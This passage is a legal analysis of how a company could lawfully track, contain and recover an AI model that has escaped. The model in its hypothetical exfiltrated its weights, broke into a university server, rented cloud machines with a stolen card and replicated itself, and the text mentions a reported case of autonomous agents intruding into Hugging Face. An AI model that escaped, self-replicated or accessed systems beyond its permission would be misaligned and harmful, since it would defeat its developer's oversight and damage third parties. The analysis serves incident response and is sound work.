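The CFAA's exception covers only "lawfully authorized" activity, so an agency still needs a warrant or some other legal basis for what it does. Prosecutors have used such authority for operations that would be very risky for a private company. The Department of Justice's *Cyberlaw* (2025) lists removing malware from infected computers and sinkholing botnets (networks of hijacked machines) among the department's successes.

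Reporting an incident to the FBI does not extend the § 1030(f) exception to the company that reported it. Carlin thinks agencies could arguably deputize private security firms under § 1030(f), but this reading is contested. At a minimum, the company would have to show that it was taking part in a lawful government operation.

### British and European law

Under British law, the owner has a slightly better argument for looking at the model but hardly any for shutting it down. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offense by making a computer perform any function with intent to secure access that the person knows to be unauthorized, even if they obtain no information and cause no damage. Access is unauthorized if the person is not entitled to control access to "the program or data" and does not have consent from someone who is. The owner could argue that it is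 entitled to control access to its own model, wherever the model is. But that argument would not cover the server's logs or the university's files, and an investigator would find it difficult to look at the model without also accessing them.

Under section 3, which covers acts that impair a computer, authorization comes from the person responsible for the computer. The owner of a program running on it has no obvious right to authorize a shutdown. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) warns that such laws may not distinguish defensive from offensive access, and that a well-meaning defender could only hope prosecutors would use their discretion.

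EU Directive 2013/40 sets minimum rules that member states write into their criminal codes. States must punish intentionally accessing an information system "without right" by infringing a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. Access is "without right" if neither the owner nor another right holder of all or part of the system has authorized it and national law does not otherwise permit it.

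Holding rights in the model is not enough, because the relevant rights are those in the computer system. The directive also requires states to punish serious cases of deleting data or making it inaccessible without right. Entering an unprotected German machine might fall outside the directive's minimum offense, but member states can prohibit more than the directive requires.

### Who can give permission?

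Of the parties who might give permission to access the Virginia cloud account, only the cloud provider is a safe choice. The cardholder doesn't control the account, and whoever opened it is poorly placed to give anyone else permission.

In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a platform could revoke a third party's access even though users had voluntarily shared their credentials, and that continued access after a cease-and-desist letter was unauthorized (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). If a genuine customer's permission can be insufficient once the platform objects, a fraudulent customer's permission carries very little weight. The Ninth Circuit distinguished *Power Ventures* in the Perplexity case but did not overrule it. Neither case involved an account rented with a stolen card, and neither decision binds federal courts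 in Virginia or Ohio.

If the model opened the account itself, the company could try to use the Perplexity ruling to argue that, if an agent is only a tool, its owner is the real account holder and can log in. But nobody at the company told the model to open an account, and claiming it would associate the company with a purchase made on a stolen card. The company would do better to send the provider the evidence and ask it to preserve the machine and suspend the account. Whether the provider may also hand over the account's contents depends on privacy law.

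The university's case is simpler because an official with authority over the server can let the company in, and the CFAA does not require the consent of every student whose data is on it. The permission should be in writing, because the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allows private organizations to monitor another organization's system and operate defensive measures on it with written authorization. However, Raghavan and colleagues noted in May 2026 that the act was up for renewal later that year. The permission should also specify which parts of the server the company may examine, because under *Van Buren* an investigator allowed into one folder can still break the law by opening another.

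The university may not want to give the company any access, especially if it is thinking of suing. In that case, the university's own staff can copy the disk and stop the model while the company's engineers advise them by phone.

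## Which communications, records and personal data may an investigator collect?

If the Ohio university lets the California company onto its server, the company no longer risks a charge of unauthorized access, but other laws still limit what it may read there. US law has separate rules for messages in transit, stored messages and files, and addressing data (records of which computers contacted each other and when). European data protection law applies to any of this data that could identify a person, even if the investigator found it on a public web page.

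Under these rules, the cloud provider in Virginia may tell the company who rented the account, how they paid and where they logged in from, but it usually may not hand over the files in the account, even if those files are the company's own weights. The FBI would generally need legal process, such as a warrant or subpoena, to get any of this information, even the account details.

### Reading messages in transit

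The Wiretap Act's main section, the U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023), makes it a crime to intentionally intercept an electronic communication, punishable by up to five years in prison. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, intercepting means acquiring a communication's contents with a device, and contents include any information about its "substance, purport, or meaning". In *Konop v. Hawaiian Airlines* (2002), the Ninth Circuit held that the acquisition must happen during transmission. Capturing live traffic on the university's network therefore falls under the act, but reading a log already saved on the server generally doesn't.

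The act probably protects traffic between machines too, because its definition of an electronic communication covers any transfer of data and doesn't require a human author. If one copy of the model posts a command and another downloads it, an investigator who captures the download would need an exception to the act. The more realistic legal risk comes from students and staff, who could sue for damages if the capture also picks up their messages.

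The act also covers anyone who gets someone else to intercept traffic illegally, or who uses the contents while knowing or having reason to know that they were illegally intercepted. If a security vendor offers the company a recording of the copies' traffic, the company needs to find out how the vendor got it.

A private investigator is most likely to rely on consent. A private person may intercept a communication if they are a party to it or if one party has agreed beforehand. Many universities make users accept monitoring as a condition of using the network, which may cover the users' own traffic. For the copy's traffic, the investigator would most obviously ask the platform that hosts the code repository, because it is at the other end of the connection. It is less clear that the university counts as a party just because the copy is using its server. The company could argue that its model's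 messages are its own, but those would include the messages the model used to break into a university.

Consent doesn't protect a private person who intercepts a message in order to commit a crime or a tort. Outcomes on this point vary from court to court, according to WilmerHale's *2025 Year in Review* (2026), which covers lawsuits over web tracking. An investigator who captures traffic to preserve evidence should be safe, but one who captures it to get the password for the German machine and log in might lose that protection.

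A separate exception lets providers of communication services intercept messages in the normal course of business if this is necessary to run the service or protect their own "rights or property". The university probably qualifies, since it gives students and staff email and internet access. The exception also covers a provider's agents, so the university could appoint a security firm, or perhaps the California company, to capture the copy's traffic. But the work would have to protect the university, so looking for other copies of the model on the company's behalf would be harder to justify.

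Anyone may read communications on a system configured to make them "readily accessible to the general public". This exception covers the commands in the public repository. It probably also covers the public files that HiddenLayer downloaded after the Hugging Face attack, including those their owners had never meant to publish. It does not necessarily cover unencrypted traffic. In *Joffe v. Google* (2013), the Ninth Circuit refused to apply it to data that Google's Street View cars had collected from unencrypted home Wi-Fi networks.

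Courts are still working out how the act applies to ordinary web browsing. The *U.S. v. Burke Order granting motion to dismiss* (2025), from a federal court in Florida, addresses whether the basic ban would cover streaming a video or visiting a public web page if there were no exceptions. An investigator who only reads public pages faces little legal risk in practice, but the question shows how broad the ban is without its exceptions.

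Decoy servers raise few problems under the Wiretap Act, because the company is a party to whatever a returning copy sends them. But Raghavan and colleagues warn that planting software on the visitor's machine to log keystrokes or take screenshots could violate the Wiretap Act, state wiretap laws and the CFAA.

### States that require everyone's consent

Some states require the consent of every party to a communication. *Every Keystroke You Make* (2025), a study of wiretapping by websites, explains that California's 1967 Invasion of Privacy Act has a stricter consent rule than federal law. The act lets victims sue for $5,000 per violation without proving actual loss.

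Ohio and Virginia follow the one-party rule, but that doesn't necessarily protect the company. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), the California Supreme Court applied California's rule to a brokerage whose Georgia office had recorded calls with clients in California, although Georgia law allowed the recording. If the university's network carries messages to or from people in California, capturing them could lead to a lawsuit there even if it is lawful in Ohio.

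British law is also stricter than US federal law, because under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 interception by consent normally requires both sender and recipient to agree. However, whoever controls a private network does not commit the act's criminal offense by intercepting traffic on it or letting someone else do so. A British university could therefore probably invite the company to capture the traffic without exposing the company to prosecution for that offense.

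### Is an escaped AI a "computer trespasser"?

In 2001, Congress added an exception to the Wiretap Act for hacking cases. Section 2511(2)(i) lets a person acting "under color of law", meaning with government authority, intercept a computer trespasser's communications without a wiretap order. A private company can't use the exception on its own initiative. The FBI could use it to monitor the copy in Ohio if four conditions hold.

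1. The owner or operator of the computer must authorize the interception. In Ohio this is the university. On rented infrastructure it may be less clear whether the provider or the customer is the one to ask, as with the hacked application at Modal.

2. The person intercepting must be "lawfully engaged in an investigation". The text doesn't limit this to police, so a regulator or a public AI institute might qualify if it had legal power to investigate. Curiosity about an interesting model would not be enough.

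3. There must be reasonable grounds to believe that the contents will be relevant to the investigation. Commands sent to an escaped model would easily meet this test.

4. The interception must not acquire any communications except those to or from the trespasser. This is the hardest condition to meet in practice. If the copy runs under its own account and connects to a single known address, investigators can filter for that traffic. If it has taken over a professor's account, its messages and the professor's may look much the same.

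The exception also depends on who counts as a trespasser. The U.S. Code defines one as "a person who accesses a protected computer without authorization". Under the act, "person" covers government employees and agents, individuals, partnerships, associations, joint stock companies, trusts and corporations, but not software. Read literally, the exception therefore doesn't cover an AI that broke in without anyone telling it to.

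The government could answer that a person accessed the server through the AI. This is straightforward if a thief is posting the commands, because the thief is the trespasser and the model is the tool. If the model escaped by itself, the only person who could count as the trespasser may be its owner. The Ninth Circuit's ruling on Perplexity gives this argument some support, because it treated a shopping agent as its customer's tool. But Perplexity's customers had asked the agent to shop, while nobody asked the escaped model to enter a university's server.

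A court might also consider the exception's purpose. Congress wanted hacking victims to be able to invite investigators in, and it reasoned in the definition that someone who breaks into a computer has no reasonable expectation of privacy in messages sent through it. An AI has even less claim to privacy than a human hacker, so it would be strange to give its messages more protection. Still, a court would have to go beyond the written definition to apply the exception to an AI. No court appears to have decided the question, so the safer course for the FBI is to get a court order or rely on another exception.

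Treating the AI's owner as the trespasser would create another problem. The definition of a trespasser excludes anyone the computer's owner or operator knows to have an existing contract for access to all or part of the computer. OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer when its agents broke in. If OpenAI counted as the person behind them, the exclusion could arguably cover it, although Hugging Face didn't know that its customer was the intruder. In the hypothetical, the exclusion might also cover whoever rented the Virginia account, depending on whether a contract made with a stolen card counts.

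### Recording addresses without contents

A private investigator may break the law even by recording only where traffic comes from and goes to, without reading it. The pen register statute, in the U.S. Code's *Pen Registers and Trap and Trace Devices* (2024), bans the use of devices and processes that record routing and addressing information unless the user has a court order or an exception applies. Only government attorneys and state investigators may apply for the order. A violation carries up to a year in prison.

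The main exceptions are for providers of communication services. A provider may record addressing data to run or protect its service, to protect its users from abuse, or with a user's consent. The university can therefore log every address that the copy contacts. The text contains no such exception for an outside company that installs its own recorder, even if the university agrees. The simplest solution is for the university to record the data itself and share the results, or to make the company its agent.

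Addressing information isn't always easy to distinguish from content. In *In re Zynga Privacy Litigation* (2014), the Ninth Circuit treated the web address of the page a user had been viewing as record information, but suggested that an address containing search terms could reveal content. If the copies include their reports in the web addresses they request, as malware sometimes does, an investigator who records full addresses may be intercepting messages. Recording only the numerical network addresses, times and volumes is safer.

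In certain emergencies, police may start recording before they get a court order, but they must obtain one within 48 hours. These emergencies include an ongoing attack on a protected computer that is a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. The rule would suit a fast-moving copy of the AI, provided that its attack counts as a crime when no human intended it.

### What may a cloud provider hand over?

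The Stored Communications Act covers stored messages and files. Section 2701, in the U.S. Code's *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access*, makes it a crime to enter a communication service's facilities without authorization and obtain, alter or block access to a message in electronic storage. The service provider can authorize access, so the university could let an investigator examine its mail server. "Electronic storage" includes only temporary storage during transmission and copies that the service keeps for backup. An email waiting for delivery qualifies, but the model's weights on a research server probably don't.

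Section 2702, which FindLaw reproduces in full, limits voluntary disclosures by companies that offer communication, storage or computing services to the public. It distinguishes the contents of communications from records about a customer. The rules for the Virginia account are roughly as follows.

| | To the California company | To the FBI |
|---|---|---|
| **Contents**, such as messages and stored files | Generally no, unless someone entitled to consent does so or the provider needs to disclose them to protect itself | With legal process or valid consent, to protect the provider, in an emergency involving danger to life or limb, or if the provider came across apparent evidence of a crime inadvertently |
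| **Records**, such as the customer's name, payment details and login addresses | Yes | With legal process or consent, to protect the provider, or in the same kind of emergency |

The company is better placed than the FBI to get records because § 2702(c)(6) lets a provider give them to "any person other than a governmental entity", as Congress was mainly concerned with government access. The company could lawfully receive the records and pass them to the FBI, as long as it was acting on its own behalf. If the FBI had asked it to collect them, a court might treat the company as the government's agent. The provider can also refuse, and its contract or privacy policy may forbid the disclosure.

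Investigators would have difficulty relying on consent to obtain the contents. The subscriber to a storage or computing service can consent, but here the subscriber is a fraudster or the model itself. In the July attack, however, OpenAI's agents used accounts belonging to real customers, who could have consented.

The company has a better argument for getting its weights back. Section 2702 also allows disclosure with the consent of a communication's "originator". The weights reached Virginia from the company's own servers, so the company could claim to be their originator and consent to their return. This argument is untested, and a court might reject it because the model sent the weights against the company's wishes. Even if it succeeded, it would cover only the files sent from the company's servers, not what the copy wrote or collected afterwards.

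To check whether the weights are in the account, the company could send the provider a hash of them, a short code calculated from a file that works as its fingerprint, and ask whether any stored file matches. The provider may search its own systems, but by answering "yes" it would reveal something about the substance of a stored file, which might count as disclosing contents. A cautious provider could run the comparison, suspend the account if it found a match, and decline to say why. That would stop the copy, but the company would learn less about where it went next.

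Section 2702 probably doesn't apply to the university, because it covers only services offered to the public. In *Andersen Consulting v. UOP* (1998), a federal court in Illinois held that a company running an email system for its own work was not offering such a service, and a university that serves only students and staff is in a similar position. If so, the university could give the company stored messages without violating § 2702, but federal student-records law and its own policies would still restrict what it shared.

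### When is an escaped model an emergency?

Section 2702(b)(8) lets a provider disclose the contents of communications to a government body if the provider believes in good faith that somebody is in "danger of death or serious physical injury" and that the disclosure can't wait. The rule doesn't permit disclosure to the California company, however dangerous its model is.

The rule requires danger rather than injury, so a provider can disclose before an escaped model has hurt anyone, and it doesn't have to be right as long as it acts in good faith. If the model has broken into a hospital network or has been looking for ways to control industrial equipment, the provider would have good grounds to disclose. If the provider knows only that a capable model has copied itself and is running on rented servers without permission, it would have to argue that such a model is dangerous in itself. Some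 AI researchers would agree, but a provider's lawyer may be less confident that this is an emergency involving physical danger.

The legislative history in the U.S. Code's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records* (2010) supports both sides. In 2002, Congress replaced a requirement that the provider "reasonably" believe in an "immediate" danger with the current, looser wording. The same law added ongoing computer attacks to the emergencies in which police may record addressing data without first getting an order. Congress thus had computer attacks in mind when it revised the rule on disclosing the contents of communications, but it still required danger to a person's life or body.

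Even in a clear emergency, the provider may withhold the contents. LawAI, a legal research institute, writes that AI providers already have lawful ways to share critical threat information with the authorities but no clear obligation to do so. A provider worried about losing its customers' trust could reasonably wait for a warrant.

### The 2015 information-sharing act

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) gives private responders much clearer permission. It allows a private organization to monitor its own systems, and another organization's with written consent, "notwithstanding any other provision of law". Monitoring includes acquiring information stored on a system or passing through it. With the university's written consent, the company could therefore capture traffic, record addresses and read stored files on the server without having to fit each step into an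 exception in the older statutes.

The act also suits AI better than the trespasser exception does. It defines a cybersecurity threat as an action that may harm a system's security, so it doesn't matter whether a person carried it out.

But the monitoring must have a cybersecurity purpose, which means protecting a system or the information on it from a threat or vulnerability. Finding out how the copy got in and where it went would qualify, but searching the university's files for material to help the company defend against the university's lawsuit would not. Since the company is both the investigator and the likely defendant, the written consent should state what data the company may collect and how it may use that data.

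With the same kind of consent, the company may operate defensive measures on the university's server to protect the university's rights or property, such as blocking the copy's connections or removing the copy. The act doesn't cover measures that destroy, disable or substantially harm the systems of anyone who hasn't agreed, or that gain unauthorized access to them, so the company couldn't use the university's consent to send a shutdown command to a system in Germany. Raghavan and colleagues describe this limit as a hard line against operations on attackers' infrastructure.

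Organizations may also share "cyber threat indicators", the information needed to describe or identify a threat. These include signs of malicious scanning, ways of defeating security controls and the commands that control an attack. This permission overrides the limits in the Stored Communications Act, so the Virginia provider could probably send the company the copy's commands and attack scripts even though they are contents of communications. A full image of the account's disk would hardly qualify as an indicator. The hash of the weights file is more likely to qualify, since other providers could use it to find further copies.

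Before sharing an indicator, an organization must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. James Silver, a Department of Justice prosecutor, describes a similar rule for federal agencies and advises investigators to record what they share when they share it or shortly afterwards. The university could share the name of a hijacked student account if the copy was using it, but not the student's unrelated emails.

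The act protects companies from lawsuits over monitoring and sharing that follow its rules. This protection doesn't cover defensive measures, so a company that damages a research database while removing the model can't rely on it. To be protected when sending information to the federal government, companies generally have to use the Department of Homeland Security's reporting system, so emailing an FBI agent may not be enough.

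In early December 2026, the act is in force under a short extension that lasts until December 11, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). The act expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since kept renewing it through short extensions attached to government funding bills (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). A long-term renewal has support from both parties, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked it because he wants it to limit government pressure over online speech.

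Information that companies obtain under the act before it expires keeps its protection. Anything collected during a gap would again be subject to the Wiretap Act, the Stored Communications Act and the pen register statute. A Senate bill would have protected companies retroactively for the 2025 lapse, but an investigator can't count on Congress doing that. If the company is still capturing traffic in Ohio when the act expires, it should stop or find another exception that covers the work.

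Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share information on attacks. He told Roll Call that he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires. He would still like Congress to update them to cover, for example, distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on another model's outputs. He also said that uncertainty about the act may have discouraged organizations from starting to share information. An AI company that has never shared threat data would have to decide during an emergency whether to start, under a law that might expire within days.

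### European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, without distinguishing between contents, records and addresses as US law does. In *Breyer* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a changing IP address is personal data for a website operator that has legal means to have the user identified. Server logs containing IP addresses are therefore often personal data.

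Much of what the copies leave behind is not personal data. The model is not a living person, so its weights, attack scripts and messages to other copies are not personal data merely because they concern the model. The address of the Ohio server is not personal data either, because the server belongs to an institution. But a log of the same attack may include personal data, such as the login addresses of the German host's other customers, the name on the stolen card and employees' passwords. The GDPR also has no general exemption for public information, so an investigator in Europe who downloads a public dataset of stolen credentials, as HiddenLayer did in July, needs a legal basis for keeping it.

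The most suitable legal basis is Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR, which allows processing that is necessary for someone's legitimate interests unless the interests or rights of the people concerned override them. Recital 49, an explanatory passage in the GDPR, recognizes network and information security as a legitimate interest if the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. It lists emergency response teams, communication providers and security firms, among others, but not AI developers looking for their own models. However, the recital only gives guidance on Article 6, and helping to stop an attack is easy to defend as a legitimate interest.

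The closest precedent is a copyright case, *Mircom* (2021). A company claiming rights in films had collected the IP addresses of people who allegedly shared those films on a peer-to-peer network, and wanted a Belgian internet provider to name the customers using those addresses. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not in principle prevent a rights holder from systematically recording such addresses, or a provider from passing on the names so that the rights holder can sue. The requests must be justified, proportionate and not abusive, and they must have a basis in national law because EU rules on the confidentiality of communications restrict the provider's use of the data.

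The California company could use *Mircom* to defend collecting the addresses that its copies publish in the repository. Its interest is arguably stronger than a film company's, since it is trying to stop ongoing break-ins. But *Mircom* doesn't oblige anyone to help, so a host that could lawfully share its logs under Article 6(1)(f) may still decide not to.

Article 10 is a more serious obstacle to private investigation. It allows the processing of data about criminal convictions and offenses only under the control of official authority, or where EU or national law authorizes it with appropriate safeguards. In *GC and Others* (2019), the Court of Justice held that information about criminal proceedings falls under this kind of rule even if the proceedings never establish that the person committed the offense. It is less clear when a private suspicion becomes data about an offense. A log entry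 showing a failed login probably doesn't qualify, but a file naming a person as the likely thief of the weights may well do so.

This makes it easier to investigate a model that escaped by itself than one that somebody stole, because a description of an AI's behavior is not data about a person's offenses. Once the evidence points to an employee or an outside hacker, Article 10 may require the company either to find a specific national law that permits it to keep a file on that person or to leave that part of the investigation to the police.

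British law is more permissive. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended the UK's version of the GDPR to recognize detecting, investigating or preventing crime as a legitimate interest. An organization relying on this interest must still show that processing the personal data is necessary, but it doesn't have to weigh its interest against those of the people affected.

### Can the German host send its logs?

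Suppose the German host finds the copy and wants to send its logs to the California company that afternoon. Which data it may share depends on its role under the GDPR. The host normally decides how and why it keeps its own network logs, so it is their "controller" and can make its own decision about sharing them. For personal data that customers store on their machines, it is usually only a "processor", which must follow the customer's documented instructions, including on transfers abroad. If the model hacked a genuine customer's machine, the host therefore needs that customer's agreement before it sends the contents of the disk.

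The host should then reduce the logs to what the company needs, which might be the times the copy arrived and connected elsewhere, the addresses it contacted, the commands it received and the hashes of its files. It can usually remove other customers' connections. If the copy communicated only with organizations' servers, the remaining log may contain little or no personal data.

For any remaining personal data, the host can rely on its own interest in protecting its network and the company's interest in finding the model. It must be able to explain why less data would not have been enough. Because it collected the logs to run its service, it must also justify using them for a new purpose. Section 24 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act helps by letting private bodies reuse data when necessary to prosecute crimes or pursue civil claims, unless the interests of the people concerned prevail.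 It is debatable whether that section contains enough safeguards to satisfy Article 10. If the logs identify a suspect, the host would do better to give that person's name to the German police and send California only the technical data.

Rules on electronic privacy may limit the host further. The EU's ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of communications and their traffic data. It applies mainly to companies that carry communications for the public. Renting out servers doesn't by itself make the host such a company, but if the host also offers email or internet access, German telecommunications secrecy could cover some of its logs. Capturing new traffic is legally riskier than sending old logs, because Section 202b of the German Criminal Code punishes the unauthorized interception of non-public data transmissions with up to two years in prison.

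The directive also restricts the company's use of tracking beacons in Europe. Article 5(3) generally requires the user's consent before anyone stores or reads information on a user's device. EU data protection authorities interpret this broadly enough to include some tracking links and pixels. A beacon that the copy opens on the German machine might violate this rule even if it is lawful in the United States.

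The easiest way to transfer personal data from Europe to a US company is through the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, under which the European Commission treats certified US companies as offering adequate protection. The EU's General Court upheld the framework in September 2025, and the challenger appealed. If the US company isn't certified, it and the company sending the data can sign the Commission's standard contractual clauses, but they must also assess whether US law undermines the protection the clauses are meant to provide. Companies that have done this before may manage it in a day, but two companies that have never dealt with each other probably can't during an incident.

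One exception in Article 49 allows transfers that are necessary for legal claims, but the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, has advised that the mere possibility of future proceedings is not enough. The company would have a stronger basis for the transfer if it was already preparing a specific claim against the person who stole the model. Another exception covers occasional transfers that serve compelling legitimate interests and affect only a limited number of people. The host could use it only if no other route was available, and would have to inform its regulator and the people concerned. A US court order would not remove these difficulties, because the GDPR has separate rules on foreign demands for evidence.

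The quickest lawful solution may be to keep the logs in Germany. The company can send the host its hashes and a list of known addresses, neither of which needs to contain personal data, and the host's staff can search for them. They can then report that the weights are present, that the copy arrived at 14:10 and that it contacted a server in Finland at 15:02. The company can start looking for the next host while the lawyers decide whether the German host may send the full logs.

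## What can a company get from courts and other companies?

If the German host ignores the California company's message, or the cloud provider in Virginia refuses to help, the company can rely on the provider's contract with its customer or go to court. A provider can choose to suspend an account within hours. A US court can order providers to cut off servers and preserve evidence, sometimes a day after the plaintiff files suit. Microsoft and Google have used such orders against criminals with some success. But a lawsuit requires a defendant, and if the model escaped by itself, there may be nobody to sue except the company that built it.

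### Asking the provider to act

The easiest step is an abuse report, a complaint to a provider that somebody is misusing its service. The company would send the Virginia provider the address that received the weights, the exact times, the relevant log entries and a hash of the files. US law generally sets no deadline for a reply. The EU's Digital Services Act sets no fixed deadline either, but it requires hosting companies to accept notices of illegal content and handle them in a timely way, which gives the company some leverage over the German host.

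A provider doesn't need a court order to suspend a customer who breaks its terms, and those terms normally forbid hacking and paying with a stolen card. Google (2026) relied on its terms in July to act against NetNut, a network that sold access to the internet connections of at least two million home devices. It disabled the Google accounts that NetNut used to control malware on the devices.

Suspension can destroy evidence, because a machine loses the contents of its memory when it shuts down. The company should first ask the provider to copy the disk and memory, keep its logs and block the machine's outgoing connections. A provider with no stake in a dispute generally has no duty to preserve evidence for a private party until it receives a subpoena or court order, so at this stage its help would be voluntary.

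Suspension alone may also achieve little against an operator who can open new accounts, as a model with a supply of stolen card numbers could. In October 2025, Microsoft revoked more than 200 certificates that a criminal service known as Fox Tempest had obtained by fraud and used to disguise malware as trustworthy software, but the service continued. According to Internet Cases' *Microsoft secures court order disrupting malware code-signing operation*, a federal court in New York cited this failure in May 2026 as a reason to step in.

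### Suing people whose names are unknown

US federal courts let a plaintiff sue "John Doe" defendants and fill in their names later. Parties normally can't demand evidence until they have met to plan the case, which is impossible if one side is unknown. The plaintiff therefore asks the court for permission to start early, called expedited discovery. If the judge agrees, the plaintiff can send subpoenas to providers for the account holder's name, payment details and login addresses. The plaintiff can't use a subpoena to get the files in the account, because a federal court in Virginia held in 2008 that the Stored Communications Act has no exception for civil subpoenas.

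The plaintiff can also ask for a temporary restraining order without telling the defendants, who might otherwise move their servers. Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the plaintiff must show under oath that it will suffer immediate and irreparable harm before the other side can be heard. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the court can extend it. To keep the restrictions in place after that, the plaintiff needs a preliminary injunction, which requires notice to the defendants.

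Courts can act quickly. The court papers in Microsoft's *Amadey-StealC* (2026) concern two tools, one that gets criminals into computers and one that steals passwords. Microsoft sued five unnamed defendants in Miami on June 10. The next day, the court issued a restraining order, allowed expedited discovery, sealed the case and let Microsoft notify the defendants electronically. It granted a preliminary injunction on July 7. Microsoft's *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI* (2026) reports that the company disrupted more than 200 control servers and cut criminals off from over 18,000 victims' computers.

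The single day does not include the time Microsoft spent gathering evidence and drafting its papers. Microsoft has filed around 40 such cases since 2008 and has a specialized unit for them. An AI company doing this for the first time would be much slower, unless it had hired lawyers and drafted papers before anything escaped.

### What the orders have achieved

Microsoft's 2020 case against Trickbot, a network of more than a million infected devices, shows how much a court may allow. According to Raghavan and colleagues, Microsoft alleged violations of copyright, trademark and electronic privacy law, along with state torts. *Microsoft tries to take down a global criminal botnet* (Bajak, 2020) reports that a federal court in Virginia issued its order on October 6, six days before Microsoft announced the operation.

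According to Microsoft's *New action to combat ransomware ahead of U.S. elections* (2020), the Trickbot court order allowed the company and its partners to disable the control servers' addresses, make the servers' contents inaccessible and suspend all services to the operators. It also let them block the operators from buying or leasing more servers. A similar provision would be valuable against a model that keeps renting new machines, if sellers could tell that the model was the customer. Microsoft expected the operators to try to rebuild, and Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Uses Trademark Law to Disrupt Trickbot Botnet* (2020) noted that the operation did not completely disable Trickbot.

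A suit can also help identify people. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed members of a group it calls Storm-2139, who had used stolen customer credentials to enter its Azure OpenAI service and resold the access. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) includes claims under the CFAA, trademark law and the racketeering statute, a claim for bypassing technical protections on copyrighted works, and state-law claims for interfering with Microsoft's property and contracts.

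The court let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on. A spokesperson quoted in CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* said the company could then redirect the site's traffic to a sinkhole for analysis. Microsoft also obtained expedited discovery and had evidence preserved at hosts the group used. Ten weeks after suing, it named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

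The suspects supplied some of the identifying information. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes members of the network speculating about who the "John Does" were and emailing the company's lawyers to blame one another, which copies of a single model would have no obvious reason to do.

A company that identifies a suspect may still be unable to bring that person to court. In August 2025, Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a non-profit that shares information on threats to the health sector, sued the operators of the phishing service RaccoonO365. HIPAA Journal lists claims under the CFAA, the racketeering statute and the Electronic Communications Privacy Act. Microsoft (2025) reports that a New York court order allowed it to seize 338 websites. The company identified the alleged leader, a man in Nigeria, partly because the operators had accidentally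 revealed a secret cryptocurrency wallet. It could only refer him to law enforcement, and it complained that criminals exploit gaps between countries' laws. A later case did lead to two arrests, and Microsoft worked with London police on them, according to Greig (2026) in *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals*.

Legal action against a network may have only a temporary effect. In January 2026, Google acted against IPIDEA, another network that routed traffic through other people's devices. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Google took legal action to remove dozens of domains used to control the devices and route traffic through them. Millions of devices dropped out of the network, but CyberScoop notes that the operation impaired only some of its infrastructure. Google later observed that proxy operators who lose their own devices start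 buying capacity from competitors. An escaped model could recover without buying capacity, since each surviving copy could make more copies.

### What if there is no human defendant?

Every defendant Microsoft identified in the Storm-2139 case was human. In the hypothetical, the company could sue whoever rented the Virginia account and whoever posts the commands, as long as it had reasonable grounds to believe people were doing both. If the model did both, no such defendant exists, and a court can't issue an injunction against software.

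When a judge hears only one side, legal ethics rules require lawyers to disclose all important facts, including those that hurt their client, so the company's lawyers would have to say that the model may have acted alone. The judge might still grant a short order while the company investigates, because a theft is also possible and the machines are still running. An extension would be harder to get once the evidence pointed to the model.

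A court also has less power over providers when there is no defendant. An injunction binds the defendants, their agents and people who knowingly act in concert with them. The All Writs Act sometimes allows courts to order outsiders to help, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977). But a court can use the act only in support of a case it already has authority to decide.

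The company also needs a legal injury of its own. Microsoft could point to stolen credentials, counterfeit use of its brand and harm to its customers. If the California company's model broke out by itself, the clearest injuries are to the university, whose server it hacked, and the cloud provider, which probably won't get paid. The provider could bring claims much like Microsoft's against Fox Tempest, whose operators had created over 580 fraudulent accounts on Microsoft's systems. The company could offer to pay for the lawsuit and supply the technical evidence.

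The university could also sue the AI company. That would give the court a real defendant, and the two sides could agree to start discovery at once. Either could then subpoena the Virginia provider for records. The dispute would have to be genuine, because federal courts don't hear staged lawsuits. That shouldn't be difficult if the university is angry, but the AI company would have to become the defendant to get the evidence faster.

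### Could the owner recover its weights as trade secrets?

The weights of an unreleased model probably qualify as a trade secret under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep them secret, and they must be valuable because others don't have them. A defendant could argue that a company whose model escaped had not protected it properly, but the law doesn't require perfect security.

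The act allows a court to order a seizure without warning the other side. JD Supra explains that US marshals carry it out and that a court may order it only in "extraordinary circumstances". The owner must show, among other things, that:

- the person holding the secret would evade or ignore an ordinary court order;
- the owner will suffer immediate and irreparable injury without a seizure;
- the person took the secret by improper means, or conspired to do so;
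- the person has "actual possession" of both the secret and the property to be seized.

The last two conditions appear in the copy of the statute on CustomsMobile. The court, not the owner, keeps what the marshals seize. It must hold a hearing within seven days. The owner may not take part in the seizure, although the court can let an independent technical expert assist. Anyone harmed by a wrongful or excessive seizure can sue the owner.

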